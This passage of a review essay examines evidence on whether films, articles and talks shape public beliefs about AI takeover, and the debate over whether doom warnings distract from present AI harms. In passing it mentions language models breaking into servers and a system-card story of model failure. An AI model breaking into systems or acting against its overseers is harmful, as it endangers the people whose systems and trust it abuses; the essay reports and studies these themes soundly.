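Adjusting for age, sex and education doesn't solve the problem, because people who match on all three still differ in how anxious they are and what interests them. Asking the same people about AI in January and again in December, and recording what they watch in between, would at least show whether the viewing or the expectations came first. Pintér lists such long-term studies among the things the field lacks.

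### People who find screen AI realistic

In spring 2020, Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans, with quotas to match the census for age, education and gender. They asked whether entertainment media depict AI realistically, rather than counting films. Viewers who dismiss every robot film as nonsense presumably learn less from them than viewers who take them seriously.

Respondents also ticked the things they thought AI could do. About half (624 people) ticked replacing human jobs, 532 ticked running surveillance on people, and 228, or 19%, ticked taking over the world. Far more had picked killer robots (527) when asked which images they associated with AI on screen. The gap suggests that people don't believe in an image just because it comes easily to mind.

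Using entertainment as a source of information about AI was not significantly linked to believing in a takeover. People who named it as a source were more likely to tick the boxes for jobs and surveillance, but so were people who named the news. This may be partly because some people tick more boxes than others.

The paper is better known for its result about realism. According to its abstract, people who believe screen AI is realistic were more likely to see AIs as emotional partners or "apocalyptic robots" than to imagine them taking jobs or running surveillance. The abstract gives the significance of the link between beliefs about screen AI and real AI as "p < 0.5", which would be almost no evidence of anything. That is a misprint, because the paper's threshold is the usual 0.05. The wording is a more serious problem, as the paper's own counts show. They cover the 630 people who took a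 side on whether screen AI is realistic:

| What AI can do | Ticked by those who find screen AI realistic (455 people) | Ticked by those who find it unrealistic (175 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the world | 108 (24%) | 33 (19%) |
| Run surveillance on people | 207 (45%) | 104 (59%) |
| Replace human jobs | 247 (54%) | 120 (69%) |

People who found screen AI realistic were still more than twice as likely to tick job loss as takeover. The paper reports that they were 1.3 times more likely than the comparison group to believe in a takeover, but that figure is a ratio of odds (108 to 347, against 33 to 142), and the difference in percentages is five points. The paper gives a p-value of .005 for this difference, but a standard chi-square test on the printed counts gives about .19, which is far from significant. The differences for jobs and surveillance are much better supported.

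The survey is weak evidence that people who find screen AI realistic are more likely to expect an AI takeover, and better evidence that they are more relaxed about AI. Among respondents who took a side on both the realism of screen AI and AI's future, 83% of those who found screen AI realistic were optimistic, compared with 64% of those who didn't. Those who found it realistic were also far more likely to think they could have an emotional relationship with an AI.

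The titles people found realistic help explain this. *Black Mirror* came top with 57%, followed by *Her* with 54% and *I, Robot* with 51%. Only 35% thought the *Terminator* films realistic, and 49% thought them unrealistic. A respondent who said that entertainment gets AI right may well have been thinking of *Her*, a film about a lonely man's relationship with his operating system, rather than the *Terminator* films.

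Nader and colleagues also ran focus groups in which students and staff at the University of Texas watched clips of *Terminator 2*. Only one participant called such doomsday scenarios realistic, and that person rejected the film's version. The participant instead expected a superintelligence that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" and would destroy the world by accident while optimizing some product. This scenario, which does not appear in the clips, is close to the one that worries researchers.

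### Asking people what influenced them

A much simpler method is to ask people whether films have shaped their views. For *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026) asked 151 students at the Central University of Jammu, in northern India, in March 2025. They found that 53.6% agreed that science fiction films had influenced their views of AI and 13.9% strongly agreed, for a total of 67.5%. The paper's abstract describes this as two thirds of students acknowledging films as "a primary influence".

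The students agreed only that films had an influence. The survey didn't ask them to compare films with lectures, the news or their own use of ChatGPT. Two thirds of them were studying computing, so lectures could also have had a strong influence on their views. The researchers sent the survey to departments with 634 students, and fewer than a quarter replied. Students interested in robots were probably overrepresented among those who did.

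A larger problem is that people can't observe the causes of their own opinions. To know whether *The Terminator* changed their view of AI, a student would have to know what they would think if they had never seen it. Most people can only make a plausible guess, and the guess that films influenced them will seem very plausible if they have just answered several questions about films.

The Jammu answers contain a hint of this. Twenty-one of the students said they never watch science fiction, but only eight students in total disagreed that it had influenced them. At least thirteen non-viewers therefore either agreed that the films had shaped their views or took no position. They may have answered without much thought, or the films may have influenced them indirectly, for example through friends who talk about Skynet.

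The survey also provides little evidence about the direction of any influence. On a five-point scale of concern, the students gave AI surpassing human control an average of 2.82, about the same as job losses (2.84) and well below ethical misuse (3.57). If films influenced two thirds of the students, they did not make most of the students very afraid of a takeover. The results do not report a correlation between how much the students watched and what they thought about AI, which would have been more informative than the 67.5% figure.

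People can also deny an influence that others would see. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest for *Envisioning AI futures*. Eight said that science fiction had not affected how they thought about AI, though seven of them had brought it up without being asked. They may still have been right, because people mention science fiction for other reasons. In British focus groups on genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology, which Pintér describes, people often mentioned it ironically or as a joke. A reference to *The Matrix* can also be a quick way to explain an idea to someone who has seen the film.

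### Easy to imagine, hard to believe

Vicsek and Pinter's interviews come closest to a direct test of availability because they separated what students imagined from what they expected. The students were aged 19 to 23 and were not studying science or engineering. The researchers asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and in another part of the interview asked what they thought would really happen.

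Students easily imagined bad futures, including civil wars with robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third of the sample used a film as shorthand, and one student answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" Another had never seen *Terminator* but felt influenced by it. Descriptions of good futures were mostly short and domestic, with robots that cook, clean and wash the dishes. Students rarely took a good future from science fiction. One of the few films they mentioned was *Elysium*, even though it is about rich people in orbit who leave everyone else on a ruined Earth.

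Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories, which leaves people to invent a plot for success, whereas they can take one for disaster from existing stories.

But most students didn't expect the disasters. They generally treated science fiction as a large exaggeration of something real, and put its worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away if they thought them possible at all. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it completely unrealistic. These answers count against the simplest version of the availability account, in which whatever is easy to picture seems likely. A subtler version could still be true, because the students might have put the disasters even further away if they had never heard of Skynet. A few students became more positive about AI because they found the films so negative.

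The interviews can't show that films caused the gap, because good futures may be harder to describe whatever people have watched. Menninghaus and colleagues made a similar point about happiness in art, and one of the students said that a bad future has more potential for drama. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to interview people who grew up on hopeful stories about AI, or ask the same students to imagine good and bad futures for something films rarely cover, such as dentistry.

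Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 30 students in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and 30 others in 2024 and 2025. The later group relied less on films and more on their own experience, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions, although fluent chatbots made the films look more plausible to some of them. Pintér describes a similar effect of experience in a 2013 study, in which people who met a real robot adjusted the hopes and fears they had got from films. If experience does displace films, the surveys from 2015 and 2020 may overstate how much films matter now. But the two Budapest groups were small and made up of different people, so some of the change may be due to chance.

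### Absorption in *Don't Look Up*

The clearest survey evidence on transportation comes from a study of Adam McKay's satire *Don't Look Up*, which reached Netflix in December 2021. In the film, two astronomers discover that a comet will destroy the Earth and can't get the president or the television hosts to care. The comet stands for climate change. Merry and Payne surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,045 people in April and May 2022 for *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*. They wanted to find out whether people who had seen the film were more concerned about the climate, more motivated to act and more supportive of climate policy.

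Viewers who had been deeply engaged with the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes, and this was true of both Republicans and Democrats. Americans' views on climate change closely follow party lines, so a link found only in the whole sample could have arisen because Democrats enjoyed the film and were already worried about the climate.

The party comparison doesn't rule out reverse causation, though, because Republicans who already worry about the climate are more likely to be gripped by a film that mocks people who don't. Reverse causation is an even bigger problem for absorption than for viewing. People may watch a film because it is new or because someone else chose it, but how absorbed they get depends heavily on whether they already agree with it. Merry and Payne regard the result as a sign that absorption can shape public opinion. That may be true, but the survey results would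 look much the same if people's existing opinions determined how absorbed they got.

The result is also hard to apply to AI because *Don't Look Up* was made to persuade people about a problem on which nearly all its viewers already had opinions, while *The Matrix* was not a campaign for anything. A film about an AI takeover might have more effect than a climate film because its viewers have fewer settled opinions, or less because they don't notice that it has a message about the real world.

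### Expecting the end of the world

Some people would expect a catastrophe even without films about one. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada about the end of the world. Nearly a third of the 1,409 people in the American national sample said they believed the world would end within their lifetime.

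That figure is surprisingly high compared with older research on a similar question. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* mentions two studies in which a slight majority thought humanity would not go extinct, and most of the others thought extinction was at least 500 years away. Many people may have changed their minds, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. "The end of the world" can mean the Second Coming, a nuclear war or the collapse of civilization, and some believers expect something better to follow, so a person can expect the world to end soon without expecting humans to go extinct.

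Billet and colleagues measured five aspects of these beliefs:

- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the respondent personally has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

They then asked about economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action against it. People who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support preventive measures. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) includes AI among the threats people react to differently depending on these beliefs. Billet also told DW that people who believe they have a part to play, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress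 others.

These are correlations too. Someone who already wants drastic action on climate change has a reason to believe that humans are bringing the end closer, and a religious upbringing could affect views of both the apocalypse and government. UBC Psychology doesn't mention any measure of what people watched, so the survey can't be used to connect the beliefs to films.

If beliefs about the cause of a catastrophe are tied to what people want done about it, then whom a story blames and whether anyone could have stopped the disaster may matter more than how frightening the story is. Surveys might learn more by asking about these details than by asking how much science fiction people watch. *Terminator 2* and *Colossus* both blame human engineers, but only the heroes of *Terminator 2* prevent the disaster. A survey that counts both films simply as science fiction would miss this difference.

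## Experiments on whether stories and warnings change minds

Researchers use experiments to test whether films make people worry about AI, because a survey could find the same link if people who already worried were more likely to watch them. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who watches or reads something, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance. If the groups give different answers afterwards, the material is probably the reason. However, the material has to fit into one session, so researchers use things like an article, a clip or a list of film titles, and they usually ask their questions minutes later.

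Nobody seems to have run an experiment that shows one group a film about an AI takeover and another group something else, then asks both how likely a takeover is. The experiments on fiction instead used film titles, pictures, a friendly robot and a rebellion against a human government. Studies of warnings dealt more directly with AI risk, but their participants read articles or listened to a speaker rather than following a story.

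### A frightening name

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". People who favor the weapons accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. Both sides assume that the name affects public opinion. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and describe the results in Good Authority. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also gave everyone a list of hit films and series, several featuring killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample got this list before the questions about weapons and half got it afterwards. Putting the list first is called priming, which means bringing an idea to mind just before a question to see whether the answer changes.

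Neither the name nor the list made a significant difference in the sample as a whole. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had also found that calling a ban campaign the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not affect support for it. When people explained their fears in their own words, they mostly gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more strongly still if they saw the list of films first. The link with viewing has the same problems as any survey result, because viewing wasn't randomly assigned. The effect of the list's position is better evidence, because the order was randomized. But Young and Carpenter found that effect only among the most committed fans, and results confined to one small subgroup are often flukes. Fans also may not be more suggestible than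 other people, since the list reminds them of more films they have seen.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021) showed a national sample of Americans either no picture or pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. The choice of picture did not affect their opinions of AI, but the text they read did. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box, though this comparison can't show whether the first description raised support, the second lowered it, or both.

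Public opinion about autonomous weapons can also change. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter, reports that public support rises when researchers present the weapons as more necessary. So stubbornness alone doesn't explain why the phrase "killer robots" didn't affect people's opinions. A text's claims about a technology seem to matter more than a scary name or picture.

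### Ninety minutes with a robot

A list of titles exposes people to very little fiction. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed participants a whole film. They randomly assigned 29 students to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot, and 27 to watch *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), about journalists who interview a man with a time machine. The films make a good comparison because they are about equally long, had the same IMDb rating, and absorbed their audiences almost equally (5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale).

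Afterwards the students answered questions about care robots on five-point scales. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what such robots are for, by a full point. Their willingness to use one was only 0.16 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .54).

Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film made robots more acceptable indirectly, in three steps:

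1. Watching the film raised clarity by 1.00 point.
2. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more on a scale of how well care robots fit the student's own principles and self-image.
3. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.79 points more willingness to use a robot.

Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.30, which is statistically significant. But only the first step is experimental, while the other two are correlations between the students' own answers, and a student who already likes robots will give warm answers to all the questions. If this route added 0.30 and the film's direct effect was 0.03, the remaining routes must have subtracted about 0.17 to leave a total of 0.16. Appel and colleagues suggest that getting a clearer idea of a robot can also put people off.

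Even the clarity result is less impressive than it looks. One of the statements used to measure it was that the student could name several chores a robot could do for elderly people, and half the students had just watched an 89-minute film in which a robot looks after an elderly man.

With only 56 students, the experiment also can't rule out a change in willingness, plausibly anywhere from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7. More absorbed viewers were no more affected by the film than others, which counts against the theory of narrative transportation, but a sample this small could easily miss a difference.

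The robot in *Robot and Frank* is likeable, so we can learn little from it about how a hostile machine like Skynet affects viewers. Appel and colleagues accept that a film about human arrogance and a dangerous machine might have had a more negative effect. They also describe experiments by David Rapp and others in which people used information from a story to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story was fantastical. If that holds for films, the time travel in *The Terminator* may make viewers a little less likely to apply what they see to real AI.

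### A rebellion against people

Dystopian fiction has changed opinions more clearly, though not about AI. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris ran three experiments, with 272 adults whom they recruited online and more than 700 college-age people. In each, one group read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, in which a brutal government makes teenagers fight to the death. A control group went straight to the questions. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, asked how far various actions are justified against an unjust government, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). These are the averages for the three experiments together:

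| Action | *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Damaging property | 34 | 28 |
| Cyber-attacks | 34 | 30 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

The story did not change people's views of civil disobedience, which most already approved of. It raised approval of armed rebellion by 7 points, or about a third, but the answers of people who saw it were still much closer to "never" than to "always". Another dystopian story, *Divergent*, had similar effects.

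To test whether any violent film would have the same effect, Jones and Paris showed another group violent scenes from the *Fast and the Furious* films, and found no significant increase. In the third experiment, they used news reports and footage of real anti-government protests in Thailand, with tear gas and bloody injuries, and these also had little effect. In an article for Good Authority, they conclude that the stories have an effect beyond that of the violence and protest in them.

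The comparison with action films supports this well, but the third experiment is weaker than Jones and Paris's article suggests. People who saw *The Hunger Games* approved of violent protest and armed rebellion only 5 points more than people who saw nothing, and neither difference was significant on its own. The differences were larger when compared with the news group (7 and 6 points). Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction and make significance easier to reach. The pooled result for armed rebellion would still be significant in a two-tailed test, but some of the smaller results might not be.

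Researchers found no sign that dystopian stories make people give up on politics. Trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 among participants exposed to *The Hunger Games* and 37 among those who were not.

The audience seems to have picked up a view of what people may justifiably do to a bad government. The questions didn't cover how likely such a government is. A film about an AI takeover could similarly change what viewers think is justified against a reckless AI company without changing their estimate of the danger. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test.

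### Articles that frighten or reassure

Warnings are easier to study than films because researchers can rewrite an article to suit their question. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on catastrophic risk from AI. According to *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, all three said that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

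The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest rating. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, so it might have had a larger effect if they had believed it more.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency that would oversee AI as the Food and Drug Administration oversees medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. The experiment therefore shows that an article about AI risk can increase support for regulation, but it doesn't show that hope works better than fear. An automatic summary posted under Roniger's article wrongly presents the hopeful article's higher result as a finding.

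Roniger also found that people supported regulation more if they felt more afraid or thought regulation would be effective. That might explain how a hopeful article can do as well as a frightening one, since it gives readers a reason to think something would help. But the fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

Roniger is frank about the dissertation's limits, which include too many tests without firm hypotheses. A commenter on the article also pointed out that the dissertation tested only one article for each emotion, so a better example or a clearer paragraph in one of them could have produced the differences.

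Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles also said they were slightly more likely to look for information about AI risk and talk about it. Such intentions are poor evidence of what people do. In *When Fear Backfires*, a study of threatening messages on subjects such as the risks of new vaccines, fearful participants wanted to share more tweets but wrote shorter summaries of what they had read and finished sooner. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction will not build the public movement that AI safety needs. Roniger's results don't settle whether this is right, because a person can rate the risk 7 out of 7 and still not act on it.

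### The doomsday packet

Critics often complain that describing AI in human terms, as a thing that "thinks" and "decides", misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the effect of such language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. They gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI in two versions, with and without this language, and found that it made little or no difference to readers' views.

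The researchers needed to know whether any reading could change people's views within an hour, so they gave another 97 people a packet of extracts about catastrophic risks and asked them questions before and after they read it. One extract warned that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence that their view of AI's effect on society had changed was overwhelming. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, which means that a change fitted their answers about 147,000 times better than no change did. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change, so a small shift that nearly everybody makes can produce a huge one.

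The factor for safety testing was 37, which is still strong, but the two surveys asked different questions about testing, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the second set drew more doubtful answers, confidence would appear to fall whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. Neither result comes from a comparison with the 718 people in Hou and colleagues' study who read something else.

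The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed what people thought about losing control of AI, even though that is the core of the takeover scenario. The questions before and after were again different. On jobs, the evidence favored no change. So these readers came away thinking AI was bad for society without clearly becoming more convinced of any particular way it might go wrong.

### Forecasts with a date

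In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people who ignore AI risk because it feels far away would worry more if the date were closer. According to UC Merced's summary of the experiment, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the 2,440 American adults who took part were split into four groups. Three read that AI capable of replacing human workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth got no forecast.

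The closer dates generally did not cause more concern. Together, the three forecasts made people somewhat more worried about unemployment, but they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more believable than a claim that their jobs would disappear within two years. Their explanation fits Roniger's finding about credibility. The 2060 result may also mean very little, because one forecast can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it without any real difference between their effects.

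This experiment was about unemployment, and a forecast of human extinction might have a different effect. People may also take forecasts with short timelines more seriously now than they did in early 2024. But *The As-If Machine* (2026) found a similar gap between concern and policy views. Its personalized simulations made two long-term risks unrelated to AI feel close to participants, but changed their attitudes to satellites and science funding less reliably. Feeling close to the risk was associated with a larger difference in attitudes to satellites than to science funding, perhaps because fewer people had already made up their minds about satellites. If so, warnings about AI should have the most effect on people who have barely thought about the subject.

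### An evening at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 gives some support to that idea. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. Kestin raised objections, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

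Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to restrain the companies. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most did not move at all: 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The size of the change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

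| Earlier familiarity | People | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from only two people. The rest of the pattern fits the idea that newcomers have less settled views, but Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour with Soares could have changed how much some people thought they had known beforehand.

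The audience members were not typical Americans, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their average answer before the talk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question that didn't assume unrestrained companies. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the comparison, and those who stayed to answer twice may have liked the talk more than those who didn't. The speaker was also one of the two researchers, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one, even anonymously.

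The most serious weakness is the lack of a control group. An informal online poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, shows why that matters. About 500 people estimated the risk that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe loss of power, read one short argument, and estimated it again. Their estimates rose by an average of about 1.3% (presumably percentage points). About 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.

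The pollsters included a dummy among the eleven arguments. They introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only a claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It raised estimates less than most of the others did, but people rated it the third most compelling, and overall its results looked much like the rest. Some of the apparent persuasion in a before-and-after survey may therefore be people changing their answers because they were asked twice. The Harvard results lean much more heavily in one direction, so noise alone is an unlikely explanation. But without a second audience that heard a talk about something else, there's no way to separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the occasion.

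### Comparing the effects

A few of the results fit on a common scale, if each change is divided by the full width of the scale on which people answered:

| Study | What people saw | What changed | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | A film with a friendly robot | Willingness to use care robots | 4%, not significant |
| Jones and Paris | Extracts from *The Hunger Games* | Approval of armed rebellion | 7% |
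| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | Estimated risk from AI | 6%, no control group |
| *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* | One short argument | Estimated risk from AI | About 1% |

These figures don't support a ranking of fiction against argument, because approving of a rebellion is very different from estimating a probability. The robot film's 4% is also too uncertain to count as smaller than the 7% for *The Hunger Games*. From the table, it is reasonable to expect a single session to produce a change of a few percent of the scale.

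It is mostly unknown whether such changes last. The exception is the study by Appel and colleagues, who questioned their students again after about 16 days. The students who had seen *Robot and Frank* still had a clearer idea of care robots, by 0.97 points compared with 1.00 the first time, and were still hardly more willing to use one.

Jones and Paris found a hint of longer-lasting effects. People who knew *The Hunger Games* before the experiment approved of violent action about 8 points more than people who didn't, which is close to the effect of the extracts. The story may have had a lasting effect on them, or people with a taste for rebellion may be more likely to read *The Hunger Games*. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, which is the problem experiments were meant to solve.

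### One film after a lifetime of films

Cultivation theory is about the effects of years of exposure, which none of these experiments tests. Everyone in the control group of the killer-robots experiment had spent their life in a country where jokes about the Terminator are common. Young and Carpenter therefore measured the effect of having just thought about these films, not of having grown up with them. They conclude that Americans' opposition reflects legitimate fears of the weapons more than scaremongering. Their experiment does show that the campaigners' label adds little, but it can't show where the fears came from.

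Films could have a large effect over a lifetime that an experiment testing one more film would miss, as an invented example shows. Suppose films can raise a person's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by at most 20 percentage points, and each film adds 5% of whatever rise remains. The first film adds one point and the first 30 together add nearly 16, but the 31st adds only about 0.2. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need more than 200,000 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the 31st film's effect, so an experiment with a thousand adults would almost certainly miss it.

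So a null result neither refutes nor supports cultivation, and a theory that no short experiment can refute needs some other test. Real effects may not level off as they do in the example. Jones and Paris found no clear difference between the effect of *The Hunger Games* on people who already knew it and on people who didn't, though the estimate was too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Hou and colleagues also leave open whether gradual, repeated exposure to human terms for AI would have the effect that one reading did not.

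A fairer test would expose people to these stories repeatedly. Researchers could send one group a film about hostile AI every week for six months, send another group thrillers on other subjects, and question everyone again a year later. A streaming service could run a similar test by changing its recommendations. What people had seen before the study could still affect their answers, but 25 extra films would imitate cultivation much better than a list of titles does.

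Such a trial should also measure more than fear. Vicsek and Pinter argue that research on attitudes can miss effects on what people are able to imagine. The robot-film experiment fits their argument fairly well, because the film gave students a clearer picture of a care robot without making them noticeably keener to have one. Researchers could show people either *The Terminator* or an ordinary thriller, ask them to describe life with advanced AI in 2050, and compare how many descriptions in each group include a war.

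## Whether talk of AI doom draws attention away from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to existential risk from AI reduces concern or action about the harms AI is already causing. Many critics object to warnings about extinction on these grounds. They did so repeatedly in 2023, the year hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

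### The complaint

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to talk of AI doom in May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, began warning about it publicly. They urged people to recognize "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems. In a June editorial, *Nature*'s editors wanted people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed warnings about existential risk as "fearmongering narratives". Price (2024) quotes the editorial in order to attack it in *Big bang, low bar*.

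In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender list present harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They complain that the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023 were toothless and hinted at an apocalypse instead of emphasizing real dangers. In their view, corporate labs justify this posturing with "pseudoscientific research reports" that direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. One of their examples of bad research is a Microsoft paper that claimed to find intelligence in the output of OpenAI's GPT-4.

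Much of this argument depends on how likely an AI takeover is. Hanna and Bender call it a fantasy and compare language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions at random. If they are right, time spent on the danger is wasted even when it takes nothing away from work on other harms, but some distraction might be justified if they are wrong. The comparison with a toy is much less convincing now that language models write software and break into servers, though wrongful arrests are still a real harm.

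The distraction hypothesis may mean that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms such as wrongful arrests, that newspapers and legislatures spend less time on those harms, or that money and talented people move to other work. These claims need separate evidence because one can be true without the others. For example, a legislature can ignore discrimination that voters care deeply about, and a donor can redirect a grant without changing anyone's opinion.

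In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the computer scientist Blake Richards and his co-authors suggest that a whole society can fix on one subject, because institutions, like people, have finite attention and people take cues from one another about what deserves it. That is plausible, but finite attention doesn't determine what gets dropped, so an hour spent reading about extinction might replace an hour on biased algorithms or an hour on football.

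### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Many proponents also argue that AI companies have a motive to encourage talk of doom. The *Nature* editorial, as Price quotes it, said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps tech firms because it attracts investment and weakens arguments for regulation. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) similarly suggests that frightening stories may be the best advertising there is when they appear in system cards, the documents companies voluntarily publish to describe their models' failures. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 includes one such story without mentioning that humans had prompted the model and intervened.

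In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with the tobacco executives who met at a New York hotel in 1953 and decided to keep asking for more research. AI executives instead announced that their own products might end civilization. In March 2023 Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who had called for it observed it. That September Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, repeated the warning that AI could cause human extinction, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI.

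This sequence of events is suggestive, but the Act that took effect in August 2024 is mostly not about doomsday. It grades companies' obligations by risk and bans some systems, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) criticizes it for not directly addressing human extinction. If executives hoped to shift the law's focus from present harms to the end of the world, they failed. They may still have weakened it, but ordinary lobbying could explain any weakening just as well.

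Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, split the charge into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

- more hype and investment
- executives who dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation
- companies that steer discussion towards future risks
- politicians who legislate for future AI

They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries too, and in tobacco and energy they played down the dangers. In 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety, which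 would make little sense if the company wanted people to be frightened.

Both sides use the tobacco industry as evidence. Kayser-Bril sees AI executives' warnings of danger as a new trick, while Swoboda and colleagues argue that executives who want to avoid regulation don't normally advertise the danger. Swoboda and colleagues answer the critics mostly with counterexamples, which show that companies don't always behave as the critics expect but not how often they do. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's colleagues on the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

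Companies would find it hard to clear themselves because, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes, almost every version of their pitch sounds suspicious. If they say that future AI could be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. But Willison (2026) quotes a reply to people who had urged Anthropic to run a glossy, positive marketing campaign, and who presumably didn't think that gloom was good for business.

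People's motives for talking about AI doom don't show whether such talk draws attention away from present harms. An executive could try to distract the public and fail, and an honest scientist could distract it by accident.

### Replies to the critics

One reply is that worries about AI reinforce each other. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control may start to wonder what it is doing already. Swoboda and colleagues argue that a longer list of dangers strengthens the case for regulating AI now. Brauner and Chan (2023) add in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that some measures, such as auditing AI systems, help with both present and future harms. Richards and his co-authors similarly say in Noema that work on present concerns would also counter long-term risks.

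The overlap is only partial. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a takeover, so the two aims can compete for the same budget. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a milder criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, one that doesn't require dismissing extinction. They say they take short-term and long-term risks seriously, but they think arguments about superintelligence lead to poor regulation and that holding people accountable for AI systems should come first. They wrote the paper for AlgorithmWatch, which also published Kayser-Bril's much harsher article.

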